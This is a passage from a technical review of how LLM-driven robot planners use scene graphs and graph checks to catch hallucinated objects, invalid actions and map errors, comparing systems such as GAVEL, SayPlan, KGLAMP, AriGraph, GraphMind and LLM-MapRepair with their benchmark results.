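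This raised accuracy on CypherBench from 63.4% to 88.5% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 71.8% to 94.7% for Sonnet 4.6. The repair stage contributed the most, since accuracy fell by 10.8 points without it. On a second set of 1,003 questions from Neo4j, the gains were smaller, from 47.4% to 56.3% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 56.6% to 62.5% for Sonnet 4.6. Most of the remaining mistakes on CypherBench were queries that returned plausible but wrong rows. The repair stage can't detect these because it is triggered by errors and empty results.

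### What an empty answer means

An empty query result may be correct for a planning agent, although CypherGuard treats it as a sign of a bad query. When the query for a dishwasher returns nothing, the house may have no dishwasher, the robot may not have seen it yet, or the query may be wrong. The robot should tell the person in the first case, search the house in the second, and rewrite the query in the third.

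Automatic repair can do harm if the object really is absent. After the dishwasher query comes back empty, a model told to fix it might broaden the search until it finds the sink, much as HEAL's models replaced a missing washing machine with a shower. CypherGuard partly guards against this by ending the repair if the model returns the same query again. Its lookup of stored values can also show that the database has nothing similar to "dishwasher", which is evidence that the object is absent. But Chen and Ozsoy removed questions with an empty correct answer from their second test set, so the results on that set don't show how CypherGuard handles such questions.

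A bad query is the easiest explanation to test. The agent can ask for every object class in the graph, and for the example house it gets back sink, cabinet, table, shelf and mug, none of which is another name for a dishwasher. The answer may be less clear in a real graph. The classes that Ray and colleagues use for their large graph include "appliance" but not "dishwasher", so a robot with that list would store a dishwasher as an appliance. A query for "dishwasher" would then find nothing even with the machine in plain view, and a query for "appliance" might return the refrigerator. They prompt the model to map synonyms to the listed classes, which helps it query "appliance" instead of "dishwasher" but doesn't help it tell the dishwasher from the refrigerator.

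Database warnings help with only some mistakes. Neo4j issues a notification when a query uses a label that isn't in the database, but in the example schema "dishwasher" is a property value, and any text is a valid value. A misspelling such as "dish washer" therefore produces an empty result and no warning. A count query with the same misspelling returns a row containing the number 0, which a repair stage that looks for missing rows will accept.

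An empty query result can mean that the object is absent or that the robot hasn't seen it yet, and rewording the query can't settle which. In SG-CoT's two-robot trials, one robot's lookup returns nothing while the block sits on the other robot's side of the table. The graph therefore has to record where the robot has looked as well as what it has found. For example, it could store when the robot last inspected each room and cabinet. If the dishwasher query is sound and the robot has inspected every room, it can reasonably tell the person that there is no dishwasher. If it has never entered the kitchen, it should look there first.

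## Checking a plan against the graph before acting

Even when a query returns the right identifier, the model can write a different one into the plan. Ordinary code can compare the finished plan with the graph before the robot moves, and it applies the same test every time. The test can cover the names in the plan, the preconditions of its actions, and the state of the house after the plan is carried out.

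### What an existence check guarantees

Let R be the set of objects that a plan names, V the set of nodes in the store, and O the set of objects that really exist. An existence check accepts the plan only if every member of R is also in V, written R ⊆ V. The plan's hallucinated objects are the members of R outside O. In an accepted plan, each of these must also be a node, so:

```
if R ⊆ V, then (R \ O) ⊆ (V \ O)
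```

V \ O, read "V without O", is the set of nodes that don't correspond to a real object, such as phantom nodes. If the store has no such nodes, no accepted plan contains a hallucinated object, however unreliable the model that wrote it.

The check also rejects plans that name a real object without a node. Suppose the robot has stored a reflection as a third mug, M3, and nobody has recorded the kettle in the kitchen. There are four possible cases:

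| Object in the plan | Exists | Has a node | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2 | Yes | Yes | Accepts | Correct |
| Dishwasher | No | No | Rejects | Correct |
| M3 | No | Yes | Accepts | A hallucinated object gets through |
| Kettle | Yes | No | Rejects | The robot can't use a real object |

Reducing one of these errors can increase the other. If the robot must see an object twice before it gets a node, the store will contain fewer phantom mugs but will miss more real kettles. Hypothetical nodes ease this tradeoff because the robot can go and look for the kettle. Xiao and colleagues compare a hypothetical object with a newly observed scene graph and add it to the world model only if it also fits what the model already contains.

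The same kind of test works for states. Chakraborty and colleagues report a goal that put a chair in the state "arranged", although the only permitted states were clean, free, grabbed and occupied. Checking the goal against that list would catch the error.

An existence check also accepts a real but wrong object, such as the shower used in place of a washing machine in HEAL. Rejecting a plan with the message "no such object" may even make the model more likely to substitute a wrong object, since any real object will pass.

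### Simulating the plan on the graph

A precondition check needs the state of the house at the moment of each action, so the checking program copies the graph and carries out the plan on the copy, one action at a time. In GAVEL, Wang and colleagues define each step with a transition model:

```
f(G, a) = eff_a(G)   if pre_a(G) holds
          ⊥          otherwise
```

G is the current graph and a is an action. The function pre_a tests the action's preconditions, and eff_a returns the graph with the action's effects applied. The symbol ⊥ marks an invalid step, where the simulation stops.

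GAVEL has nine actions: navigate, grasp, release, place on top, place inside, open, close, switch on and switch off. These actions have four kinds of preconditions. The robot must be near the object, the object must allow the action (a cabinet can be opened but a table can't), the gripper must be empty or full as the action requires, and any container holding the object must be open.

If every action succeeds, the program compares the final graph with the goal. It counts the plan as valid only if the plan reaches the goal, closes every container it opened, and switches off any dangerous appliance it switched on.

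Suppose the model writes this plan for the mug errand:

```
GRASP(M2)
NAVIGATETO(S1)
PLACEINSIDE(S1)
```

All the names are in the graph, so the plan passes an existence check. But the first action fails in simulation because M2 is inside C1, which is closed. The failed precondition determines the fix, so the program inserts steps to go to C1 and open it, then simulates the plan again. (In this example, a robot at an open cabinet counts as near the things inside.) M2 now reaches the sink, but C1 is left open. The program adds a trip back to close it, and the third simulation finds no errors.

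| Action | Written by | Change in the copied graph |
|---|---|---|
| NAVIGATETO(C1) | Repair | Robot near C1 |
| OPEN(C1) | Repair | C1 open |
| GRASP(M2) | Model | "M2 inside C1" becomes "robot holding M2" |
| NAVIGATETO(S1) | Model | Robot near S1 |
| PLACEINSIDE(S1) | Model | "Robot holding M2" becomes "M2 inside S1" |
| NAVIGATETO(C1) | Repair | Robot near C1 |
| CLOSE(C1) | Repair | C1 closed |

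These changes are only predictions, so they stay out of the stored graph until the robot has acted and, as in VLM-DEWM, confirmed the result.

A simulation can also expose a wrong choice of object. If the plan moved M1 instead, it would end with M2 still in the cabinet and the goal unmet. But this works only when the goal names M2. If the model that interpreted the instruction put M1 in the goal, a plan that moves the wrong mug passes every test.

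### SayPlan: returning failures to the model

SayPlan used this kind of simulation in 2023, without the automatic repair. When an action fails, the simulator returns a short message, such as "cannot pick up banana" if the banana is in a closed fridge. The message goes into the prompt and GPT-4 writes a new plan, up to five times. A path planner fills in the route between rooms, so GPT-4 can't send the robot through a wall.

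Rana and colleagues tested SayPlan on 30 planning instructions in an office with 37 rooms and counted the plans that named nodes missing from the graph. Two baselines without the feedback loop each named a missing node in three of 30 plans (10%), compared with two of 30 (6.67%) with feedback. Missing actions fell much further, from 26.7% and 20.0% in the baselines to zero. The evaluations of GAVEL, VeriGraph and KGLAMP report task success rather than missing nodes, so SayPlan's small counts are the most direct evidence on hallucinated objects among these systems.

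A difference of one plan proves little, but it fits HEAL, where models often kept an invented object even after feedback had identified it. A message that the fridge is closed practically gives the model the solution, but a model told that a name doesn't exist still has to find the right one.

The two remaining plans appear to be the ones SayPlan could not make executable in five attempts. One instruction asked for an apple from Peter's office and a Pepsi from Tobi's, and the other involved finding a rotten apple and replacing it with a fresh one. The check worked in both cases, since a robot that obeyed it would never have started, but the instructions would still not have been carried out.

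Some nodes that seem to be missing from the graph are only misnamed in the plan. For the instruction to put the printed document on Will's desk, one baseline plan has the agent pick up "printed_document", but the node is named "document" in the graph.

On the 15 longer instructions, 86.6% of SayPlan's plans were executable, compared with 13.3% for the better baseline, but only 73.3% of SayPlan's plans were correct. For the instruction to wash the dishes on the lunch table and then put the clean cutlery in the drawer, SayPlan produced a plan in which the robot moves the plate, fork and knife straight from the table to the drawer. Every object exists and the drawer is open when the robot reaches it, but nothing gets washed. SayPlan's simulator tests only whether actions are possible. Checking the plan against a goal such as washed(fork) would have caught the omission.

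### GAVEL: repairing plans by rule

Asking the model for a new plan is slow, and the new plan may contain new errors. *LookPlanGraph* therefore treats two kinds of failure differently. If the model names an object that doesn't exist, the system asks it again. If the model tries to take an apple out of a closed container, ordinary code adds the step that opens it. GAVEL makes a similar division but works on complete plans:

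```
repeat up to 5 times:
    the language model writes a plan
    repeat:
        simulate the plan and list its failures
        if there are none, accept the plan
        if no rule corrects a failure, or the corrected
            plan is one already tried, leave this loop
        apply the correction
    send the remaining failures to the language model
```

A correction can make a plan worse, so the program keeps the best version so far. It ranks plans first by whether they can be executed, then by whether they reach the goal, then by whether they leave containers and appliances safe, and finally by how little travel they require.

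Wang and colleagues trained two small models that extract the objects and the goal from the instruction before planning starts. The planning model then receives the instruction, the graph, the goal, the action definitions and GAVEL's estimates of which rooms unseen objects are in.

The first test had 100 household tasks from BEHAVIOR-1K, such as fetching objects and operating appliances. The reference plans averaged 12.2 actions. Two open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, wrote the plans, and each success figure is an average over five runs.

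| Method | Qwen3-4B: success (%) | Qwen3-4B: model calls | Qwen3-8B: success (%) | Qwen3-8B: model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plan, no checking | 21.8 | 1.0 | 41.2 | 1.0 |
| Failures returned to the model, as in SayPlan | 55.4 | 3.4 | 76.4 | 2.7 |
| Repair by rule only | 67.7 | 1.0 | 76.2 | 1.0 |
| GAVEL: repair by rule, then the model | 88.8 | 1.7 | 91.8 | 1.5 |

Every method received the same graph, including the one in the first row, so the rise from 41.2% to 91.8% comes from checking and repairing plans. With the graph but no checks, Qwen3-8B failed most of the tasks.

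With Qwen3-8B, rule-based repair succeeded as often as repeatedly querying the model and used about a third as many calls. Combining them did much better than either alone, so they must fix partly different failures.

The second test had 500 instructions, each with two to five independent tasks, and the robot didn't have the locations of all the objects. Qwen3-8B wrote the plans.

| Method | Success (%) | Planning time (seconds) |
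|---|---|---|
| One plan, no checking | 19.9 | 31.8 |
| Failures returned to the model, as in SayPlan | 75.6 | 51.4 |
| Actions derived from the graph, as in EPoG | 60.2 | 13.9 |
| GAVEL | 92.6 | 39.3 |

EPoG, a planner that also stores guesses about unseen objects, derives actions from the differences between the current graph and the goal graph. In this test, it failed on exactly the 199 instructions that required an appliance. For example, the graphs may differ in whether a plate is washed, but that difference doesn't show that the robot should run the dishwasher. The language model supplies this knowledge, and the graph then shows whether its plan can work.

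GAVEL also uses its estimates of where objects are to decide which task to do next. The most likely room for an unseen object was the right one in only 47% of 832 test cases, so GAVEL keeps the full probability distribution over rooms and updates it after each task. Compared with a version that committed to the most likely room, this shortened the average journey from 82.5 to 78.0 metres but didn't affect success. With perfect knowledge of object locations, the average journey was 56.2 metres.

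In the third test, Wang and colleagues compared small and large models on 100 of the 500 instructions:

| Model | Alone (%) | With GAVEL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.4 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.6 | 89.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.6 | 99.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 38.6 | 99.4 |

Surprisingly, GPT-5.6 Sol alone did barely better than Qwen3-8B, partly because an instruction counts as failed if any one of its tasks fails. Instructions averaged about 3.9 tasks, so a 24.6% success rate on whole instructions corresponds to roughly 70% per task if failures are independent.

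GPT-5.6 Sol took 16.5 seconds on average both with and without GAVEL, so GAVEL can rarely have made it plan again. Nearly all of the improvement must come from rule-based corrections to the first plan, such as adding a step to go to an object, open its container or close it afterwards. These rules can't work out which real object an invented name was supposed to mean. This suggests that the large models' failures were mostly missing steps, so the jump from 24.6% to 99.2% is weak evidence that checking prevents hallucinated objects.

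The test also suits GAVEL, because the program that scores the plans follows the same kind of action rules as the program that checks them. If a successful plan must close every container it opens, as GAVEL's definition of the problem requires, a plan for a five-task instruction fails if it leaves a single door open, which a household might not mind.

The scoring program keeps the real floor plans and measures real routes, but it treats handling an object as a change of symbols. Wang and colleagues ran the 100 single tasks in BEHAVIOR-1K's own simulator, OmniGibson, and got the same outcome each time. Neither GAVEL's graph nor its checks cover geometric feasibility, so the plan would still pass if M2 stood too far back for the arm to reach or if the cabinet door hit a chair.

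*PerceptTwin* (2026) describes software that turns a robot's scan into a simulation, which imitates the room more closely than a graph does. The model refines its plan in this simulation. The conversion adds another source of error, because when the software fails to separate an object cleanly from its surroundings, the simulated object has holes in it.

Most of GAVEL's remaining failures arose before planning. Of the 38 failures in the second test, 21 came from extracting objects, nine from plans that missed the goal, and only five from plans that were impossible to carry out. Extraction mistakes are hard to catch later because GAVEL adds the extracted objects to the graph and then checks the plan against that same graph.

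### VeriGraph: checking against a faulty graph

The GAVEL experiments started from reliable graphs, while *VeriGraph* (Ekpo, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2024) had a model build the graphs from photographs. GPT-4V produced one graph of the objects on a table and another of the desired arrangement, and GPT-4 planned the moves between them. A move was valid if the object was in the graph and had nothing on top of it. GPT-4 proposed a few moves at a time and received the updated graph along with any error.

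The table compares this with a plan that GPT-4 wrote in one go, without checks. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Task | One plan, no checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| Stack all the blocks | 35 | 65 |
| Arrange blocks as in a photograph | 67 | 86 |
| Arrange kitchen objects as in a photograph | 50 | 55 |
| Follow a written instruction | 73 | 65 |
| Solve a tangram puzzle | 72 | 72 |

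The checks helped more when the graphs were more accurate. GPT-4V produced a correct graph for every block scene, and the checks raised success on the two block tasks by 30 and 19 points. Only 65% of its kitchen graphs were completely correct, and the checks added five points there. With written instructions, success fell by eight points. Ekpo and colleagues attribute this partly to errors in the graphs, and they report that the checked planner succeeded in nearly all cases when the graphs were correct.

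An error in the graph can make the check accept a bad action or reject a good one. If a cup stands on a plate but is missing from the graph, the check lets the robot move the plate with the cup still on it. If the graph shows a cup on an empty plate, the check rejects any attempt to move the plate until the plan first removes the imaginary cup, so the check itself brings a hallucinated object into the plan. Ekpo and colleagues found that hallucinated objects and wrong relations in their graphs sometimes led to invalid plans, and that the checks couldn't correct such graphs.

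### Planning from the graph instead of checking afterwards

A classical planner can avoid many of these repairs, because its plans meet every stated precondition. OntoPlan takes the planner's initial state directly from its graph database, while language models write the goals and any restrictions. If the instruction is to open every door except the one to the home office, the software adds a flag to the PDDL problem. The flag becomes true if the robot opens the office door, and the planner must find a plan that keeps it false.

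Nam and colleagues gave GPT-4o 150 tasks in five buildings, with up to 1,269 objects in a scene. OntoPlan completed 89% of the tasks, and the team's own implementation of SayPlan completed 27%. DELTA completed only 13%, although it uses the same classical planner as OntoPlan, so a classical planner is not enough if the problem it receives is wrong. The systems also differ in how they search the graph and divide up the task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planning from the stored graph.

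In OntoPlan, code copies the facts from the graph. Shek, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *KGLAMP*, let a language model write them, with the graph as its guide. Their system plans for several robots with different abilities, and its graph has three parts:

| Part of the graph | Example |
|---|---|
| Relations between objects | (cup, on, table) |
| Properties of objects and abilities of robots | (robot_A, has_capability, pickup) |
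| Locations that robots can reach | (microwave, at_location, location_1) |

The model first turns the instruction into a goal. It then extracts the relations, properties and locations relevant to this goal in separate steps, and combines everything into a PDDL problem. Each step uses the results of earlier ones and at most one part of the graph. This keeps the prompts focused, but the model can still omit a fact or write an invalid predicate.

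A check also depends on the preconditions its designers recorded. In one KGLAMP example, the task is to put a watch and a keychain in a drawer. The task model omits the condition that the drawer must be open, so the planner doesn't detect the problem. The robot picks up the watch but can't put it in the closed drawer. The system then adds the missing condition to the graph, and the new plan opens the drawer first. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) also notes that checks before execution don't rule out unexpected results, so an agent must be able to change its plan during execution.

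KGLAMP replans after three kinds of failure: the planner finds no plan, an action fails, or a robot can't find an object. The language model proposes several changes to the graph and gives each a probability. The system tries each change on a temporary copy of the graph, writes a new PDDL problem and runs the planner. Among the changes that lead to a valid plan, it chooses the one with the highest score:

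```
score = p / (Δc)²
```

Here p is the probability and Δc is the number of steps by which the plan gets longer.

This procedure selects changes that make planning possible, whether or not they are true. Suppose the graph lists cabinet C1 as closed but lacks the fact that it can be opened, so the planner can't reach M2. The model assigns a probability of 70% to "C1 can be opened", which makes the plan two steps longer, and 30% to "C1 is open", which makes it one step longer. The scores are 0.7/4 = 0.175 and 0.3/1 = 0.3. The system would therefore record C1 as open, which is false, and discover the error only when the robot reached the closed cabinet.

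Shek and colleagues tested KGLAMP on MAT-THOR, a set of 51 household tasks for teams of simulated robots. All methods used GPT-5. In LLM+P, the model writes a PDDL problem without KGLAMP's graph. LaMMA-P splits the instruction into subtasks, with a separate PDDL problem for each. The figures are percentages of tasks completed.

| Method | 25 simple tasks | 19 complex tasks | 7 vague tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
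| GPT-5 writes the plan | 32.0 | 10.5 | 14.3 |
| LLM+P | 20.0 | 15.8 | 0.0 |
| LaMMA-P | 60.0 | 36.8 | 57.1 |
| KGLAMP without replanning | 72.0 | 47.4 | 57.1 |
| KGLAMP | 84.0 | 68.4 | 71.4 |

KGLAMP completed 39 tasks in total, and LaMMA-P completed 26. Eight of the 13 extra tasks depended on replanning. Shek and colleagues ran LaMMA-P themselves on the public version of the tasks and note that its scores differ from those in the original paper.

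They also removed the parts of the graph one after another. Overall success fell from 76.5% to 58.8% without locations, to 52.9% without locations or properties, and to 37.2% without any graph. Unlike the tests of GAVEL, this experiment varies what the model can read from the graph. But each removal seems to take away the facts along with their structure, so the experiment doesn't show whether a plain list of the same facts would have worked as well.

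Replanning matters most when the graph is missing real objects, because an existence check then blocks sensible plans. In another test, Shek and colleagues left 12 important objects, such as a tomato and a laptop, out of the initial graph. When a robot fails to find an object, or after it completes an action, KGLAMP has a vision-language model examine the camera image and add any new objects and their relations to the graph. KGLAMP completed 64% of the tasks in this test, compared with 12% for LaMMA-P.

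Both figures are whole numbers of tasks out of 25, so this test probably used the 25 simple tasks. If so, the missing objects lowered KGLAMP's score by 20 points and LaMMA-P's by 48. Shek and colleagues attribute KGLAMP's remaining losses to recognition errors and to views from which the robot couldn't identify an object in the clutter.

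## Building a map while exploring

In many of the tests described so far, the graph was complete before the robot started. A robot in an unfamiliar house starts with an empty graph and sees only the room it is in, so it has to build the graph as it explores. Mistakes in the graph lead to wrong turns, repeated visits to the same rooms, and objects that the robot has seen but can't find again. A plan check can't catch these mistakes because it relies on the same graph.

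### From an empty graph to the next room

An exploring agent repeats four steps. It extracts relations from what it sees, adds them to the graph, retrieves the part that matters for the task, and chooses the next action. Suppose the robot starts in the hallway of the example house and has to fetch the mug from the table. It sees a shelf and two doors:

```
(H1, in, hallway)
(hallway, has exit, west)
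(hallway, has exit, east)
```

It goes west and sees a sink and a closed cabinet, but no table:

```
(kitchen, west of, hallway)
(S1, in, kitchen)
(C1, in, kitchen)
(C1, state, closed)
```

The edge between the two rooms records where the west door leads, so only the east door is still unexplored. A short retrieval returns that fact, and the robot goes to the lounge.

### AriGraph: facts linked to past observations

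Anokhin, Semenov and colleagues (2025), in *AriGraph*, built this loop for text games, in which the agent reads a description of each room and picks from a list of valid actions. Their graph has two linked parts:

G = (V_s, E_s, V_e, E_e)

The semantic part, with nodes V_s and edges E_s, holds objects, places and their relations, like a scene graph. The episodic part holds the agent's history. Each node in V_e is the full text of one observation, and each edge in E_e links that text to all the facts the model extracted from it. This preserves details the model did not extract as relations, such as the exact wording of a recipe.

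After each observation, GPT-4 extracts new triplets. AriGraph retrieves the stored triplets about the same objects, and GPT-4 lists the outdated ones. If the agent picks up a broom in the kitchen, "broom is in inventory" replaces both "kitchen contains broom" and "broom is on floor". GPT-4 is prompted to keep an old triplet when in doubt, which protects useful facts but can leave outdated ones in the graph. AriGraph has no counterpart to L3M+P's verifier.

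Retrieval starts with the triplets closest in meaning to the query, then searches again from the objects in those triplets. A search for a mug might find (M1, on, T1) and then, from T1, (T1, in, lounge). The system uses these results to score each past observation:

```
relevance = (n / N) × log N
```

N is the number of facts the model extracted from the observation, and n is how many of them the search found. If the search found four of an observation's eight facts, the score is 0.5 × ln 8, or about 1.04. The formula favours detailed observations, and an observation with only one fact scores 0 even if the search found it, because ln 1 = 0.

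Ordinary code also uses the graph to list the exits the agent hasn't explored and to find the shortest route when the agent chooses a command such as "go to kitchen".

Anokhin and colleagues compared the graph with five other kinds of memory, using the same planning and decision prompts for each. These were the full history, a running summary, ordinary retrieval of similar observations, Simulacra (which also weighs how recent and important a memory is) and Reflexion (in which the agent writes notes after a failed attempt and tries again).

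| Game | Size | With AriGraph | With the other memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure Hunt | 12 rooms, 4 keys | Solved in about 50 steps | None solved it |
| Hardest Treasure Hunt | 36 rooms, 7 keys | Solved | None found the second key |
| Cleaning | 9 rooms, 11 misplaced items | Highest score, but below the best human players | Lower scores |
| Cooking | 9 rooms, 3 ingredients | About as good as the best human players | Only Reflexion finished, on its second attempt |

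These results average the best three of five runs, so they leave out some failures. The full history was less useful in the cleaning game, where the agent keeps moving objects, so old locations become misleading. By step 150, the full-history agent was also reading about 14,000 tokens per step, compared with 6,000 for AriGraph, 4,000 for ordinary retrieval and 3,800 for the summary.

In the dungeon game NetHack, an agent that saw only its current room averaged 593 points with AriGraph. Another agent with the same limited view and no map averaged 342, and one given a description of everything explored on the level averaged 675. Each average covers only three runs, and the AriGraph agent also had a different planner from the other two.

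The extended version of the paper, *AriGraph* (2024), explains that the researchers didn't measure whether the graphs were correct, because a model can express the same layout in many ways. The game results therefore show that agents did better with the graph, but not how often the graph had a room or an object in the wrong place.

### GraphMind: a graph compared with a list

*GraphMind* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did measure map errors. It used BabyAI, the grid world in which Chen and colleagues had tested queries on complete graphs, but its agent had to discover the rooms itself and couldn't see through doorways, even open ones.

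To update the graph, the system asks a language model whether the agent has passed through a door, what the agent can see, whether the room is known or new, and what should change in that room's entry. A wrong answer about the door can corrupt the whole map, so the model answers that question five times and the system uses the majority answer. The planner can look up a room and its neighbours, the route to the nearest known object of a given kind, or the route to the nearest closed door. It then writes instructions such as pass_door(grey door), which a conventional program carries out.

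One comparison system stored the same kind of observations in a growing list, and another had no memory. All three used the same planning instructions. Each mission was either to put one object next to another or to find a key and open a door. Each figure is the percentage of runs that succeeded, out of 30 for nine rooms and 36 for the larger layouts.

| Mission and planner | Graph | List | No memory |
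|---|---|---|---|
| Put next to, 9 rooms, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.7 | 36.7 | 36.7 |
| Put next to, 9 rooms, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.0 | 43.3 | 56.7 |
| Open door, 9 rooms, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.0 | 70.0 | 66.7 |
| Open door, 9 rooms, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.3 | 76.7 | 73.3 |
| Put next to, 16 rooms, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.2 | 33.3 | – |
| Put next to, 49 rooms, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.3 | 33.3 | – |

The graph helped most when the agent had to find two objects and bring them together. It made little difference for opening a door. In four-room layouts, Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better on the two-object task with the list than with the graph (90.0% against 83.3%). In one run with the list, the planner confused two green doors in different places. The graph distinguishes such doors because it assigns each one to a particular room.

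Shin and colleagues conclude that the graph becomes more effective as the environment grows. The graph outperforms the list by a wide margin in both larger layouts, but its rise from 72.2% to 83.3% is a difference of only four runs. The agent also needed fewer steps in 49 rooms than in 16, which suggests that the larger missions weren't simply harder versions of the smaller ones.

One measure of map error is the smallest number of edits that would turn the agent's graph into the true one. In nine rooms, graphs from successful runs needed 3.25 edits on average, and graphs from failed runs needed 16.9. No run succeeded with a graph more than 20 edits from the truth. Bad maps probably cause some of these failures, but getting lost can also make a map worse, because a lost agent makes more observations and has more chances to record something wrong.

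In a typical error, the agent turned around, and the model inferred from the changed view that the agent had walked through a door. The graph then had a node for a room that didn't exist.

Keeping the graph uses more tokens than keeping the list. Shin and colleagues estimate that GraphMind uses about 1.6 times as many in total, after accounting for its shorter runs. But their estimate counts the question about doors only once per step, although it is answered five times. If all five answers are counted, their figures for nine rooms imply that GraphMind uses about four times as many tokens as the list.

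A good map also can't make up for poor execution. When a language model replaced the conventional program that carried out the instructions, the success rate in nine rooms fell from 66.7% to 20.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 70.0% to 10.0% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### GiG: a graph of the agent's own progress

An agent that knows the layout can still repeat itself. To address this, *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (Li, Yan and Mortazavi, 2026) presents GiG ("Graph-in-Graph"), a system that puts one graph inside another. The inner graph is an ordinary scene graph. In the outer graph, each node is a whole state of the scene, and each edge is the action that led from one state to the next.

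A small neural network turns each scene graph into a vector, so similar scenes have similar vectors. If the agent returns to an earlier state, the system warns the model about a loop. If the scene resembles one from a past success, the system shows the model what the agent did next. If the environment's rules are known, a lookahead module also lists the immediate result of every possible action.

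The main tests used Robotouille, a simulated kitchen in which the agent prepares sandwiches, burgers and soups. The harder version includes waiting times, such as for boiling water, that the agent can use for other work. The agent sees the whole kitchen in both versions. In ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, it has to search rooms and containers for hidden objects. The success rates in percent with Qwen3-235B were:

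| Method | Robotouille | Robotouille with waiting times | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiG | 93 | 72 | 97 |
| GiG with past successes | 97 | 82 | – |
| ReCAP (tree of subtasks) | 71 | 35 | 89 |
| ReAct (transcript of reasoning and actions) | 74 | 31 | 61 |
| ExpeL (written lessons from past runs) | – | – | 91 |

The advantage depends on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, GiG and ReAct both scored 92% on standard Robotouille.

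In the ablation on standard Robotouille, GiG scored 80% with only lookahead, 90% with only loop warnings and 95% with only past successes. Every version kept the scene graph, so the experiment doesn't show what the scene graph contributes. The ALFWorld result comes closer to showing this, because GiG ran there without lookahead or past successes. But the methods it was compared with planned in different ways, and the best of them scored only six points lower.

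GiG was also robust to false observations. When the researchers randomly added or removed items in the kitchen description every five steps, GiG stayed at 93% while ReAct fell from 74% to 62%. A later observation can correct the graph, whereas an error stays in a transcript. That correction can come quickly in Robotouille because the agent sees the whole kitchen again at the next step, but a robot exploring a house may not return to a misrecorded room for an hour.

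### Remembering the layout or searching better

These systems usually combine a map with other improvements, so a higher score doesn't show that the map was responsible. Lei, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STMA*, tested the parts separately. Their agent has a summary of past events, a graph of places and objects, a planner, and a critic that checks each action before the agent takes it. Qwen2.5-72B played 32 cooking games, eight at each of four difficulty levels. Their success rates correspond to these totals:

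| Version | Games completed |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 23 |
| No graph | 18 |
| No critic | 18 |
| Graph built from the raw history instead of the summary | 14 |
| No memory at all | 0 |
| Reflexion, the best competitor | 13 |

Removing either the graph or the critic made the agent complete five fewer games, so remembering the layout and checking actions mattered about equally in this small test. Without its graph, the agent still completed five more games than Reflexion, so about half of its lead didn't depend on the map. The agent without any memory scored zero, but this is little evidence about maps because that agent also couldn't remember the recipe.

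The agent completed fewer games with a graph built from the raw history (14) than with no graph (18). Lei and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate spatial relations in the graph. A model extracts less accurate facts from a long, unsummarised history, and the planner then relies on them.

GraphMind compares a list with a graph using the same planning instructions and executing program, but the graph also comes with route search, which could explain some of its advantage. On the nine-room object task, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 36.7% of runs with the list, 58.6% with the whole graph in its context window, and 66.7% when it queried the graph. If the context-window version had no route search, most of the gain came from organising observations by room, though with about 30 runs per version, the exact split is uncertain.

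AriGraph's baselines use the same planner, but the list of unexplored exits and the "go to" command depend on the graph. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of the map and these search aids.

Memory can also change how long an agent keeps looking. In *MNIST-PRO* (2026), agents explored a canvas they could see only in part. With all its past views available, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview stopped after 3.5 moves on average and covered 57.7% of the canvas. With a grid map instead of past views, it made 6.2 moves and covered 71.7%. Part of the improvement may come from the longer search. *Thinking on Maps* (2025) avoids much of this problem by fixing the exploration strategy while varying the memory.

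### One wrong direction, two rooms in one place

A bad map can be worse than none, so an agent needs a way to notice its own mistakes. Suppose a robot explores a larger house where every room is the same size, so each door takes it one square north, south, east or west. It starts on the porch at (0, 0). Later it goes east from the lounge to the study, but the model records the direction as north.

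| Step | New room | Recorded direction | Position in graph | True position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hallway | North of the porch | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 2 | Kitchen | North of the hallway | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| 3 | Pantry | North of the kitchen | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| 4 | Lounge | East of the hallway | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 5 | Study | North of the lounge | (1, 2) | (2, 1) |
| 6 | Bedroom | North of the study | (1, 3) | (2, 2) |
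| 7 | Bathroom | West of the bedroom | (0, 3) | (1, 2) |

At step 7, the graph places the bathroom in the same position as the pantry. The robot made the mistake at step 5, and the two edges it added afterward are correct. If it had stopped in the bedroom, nothing in the graph would have revealed the error, but a robot in the study would still look for the lounge through a south door that doesn't exist.

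*Constructing coherent spatial memory in LLM agents through graph rectification* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces LLM-MapRepair, which is built to find and fix such errors by looking for three kinds of contradiction. A topological conflict is an impossible layout, such as two rooms in the same place. A directional conflict occurs when, for example, two different rooms both lie directly north of the kitchen. A naming conflict occurs when two places share a name, as two bathrooms might.

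The system keeps a history of every edit, much as programmers do with code, so that it can trace a contradiction to its source. Each entry records the step, the edge added or removed, the observation behind the change and the model's reasoning. VLM-DEWM can undo an action that has just failed, whereas this history lets the agent go back to an edit from many steps earlier.

The search begins with the two paths that lead to the conflicting rooms:

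```
porch → hallway → kitchen → pantry
porch → hallway → lounge → study → bedroom → bathroom
```

The system then finds the last edit that both paths share. If π₁ and π₂ are the edit histories of the two paths, and τ(v) is the time of edit v, this is

LCA(π₁, π₂) = arg max τ(v), over all v in π₁ ∩ π₂

The lowest common ancestor (LCA) here is the edit that added the hallway. That edit would shift both paths equally, so it can't explain why they collide, and the possible causes are the six edges after it. The system uses the order of edits instead of the map itself because edits happen in sequence, whereas a house can contain loops.

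It ranks the suspects by a score:

```
score(e) = reach(e) + conflicts(e) + usage(e)
```

Reach is the number of rooms beyond the edge, conflicts is the number of contradictions that involve it, and usage is the number of conflicting paths that contain it. The system scales each to between 0 and 1. In this example, every suspect edge belongs to one contradiction and one conflicting path, so the order depends only on reach. The edge from the hallway to the lounge comes first, with four rooms beyond it, and the faulty edge from the lounge to the study comes second, with three.

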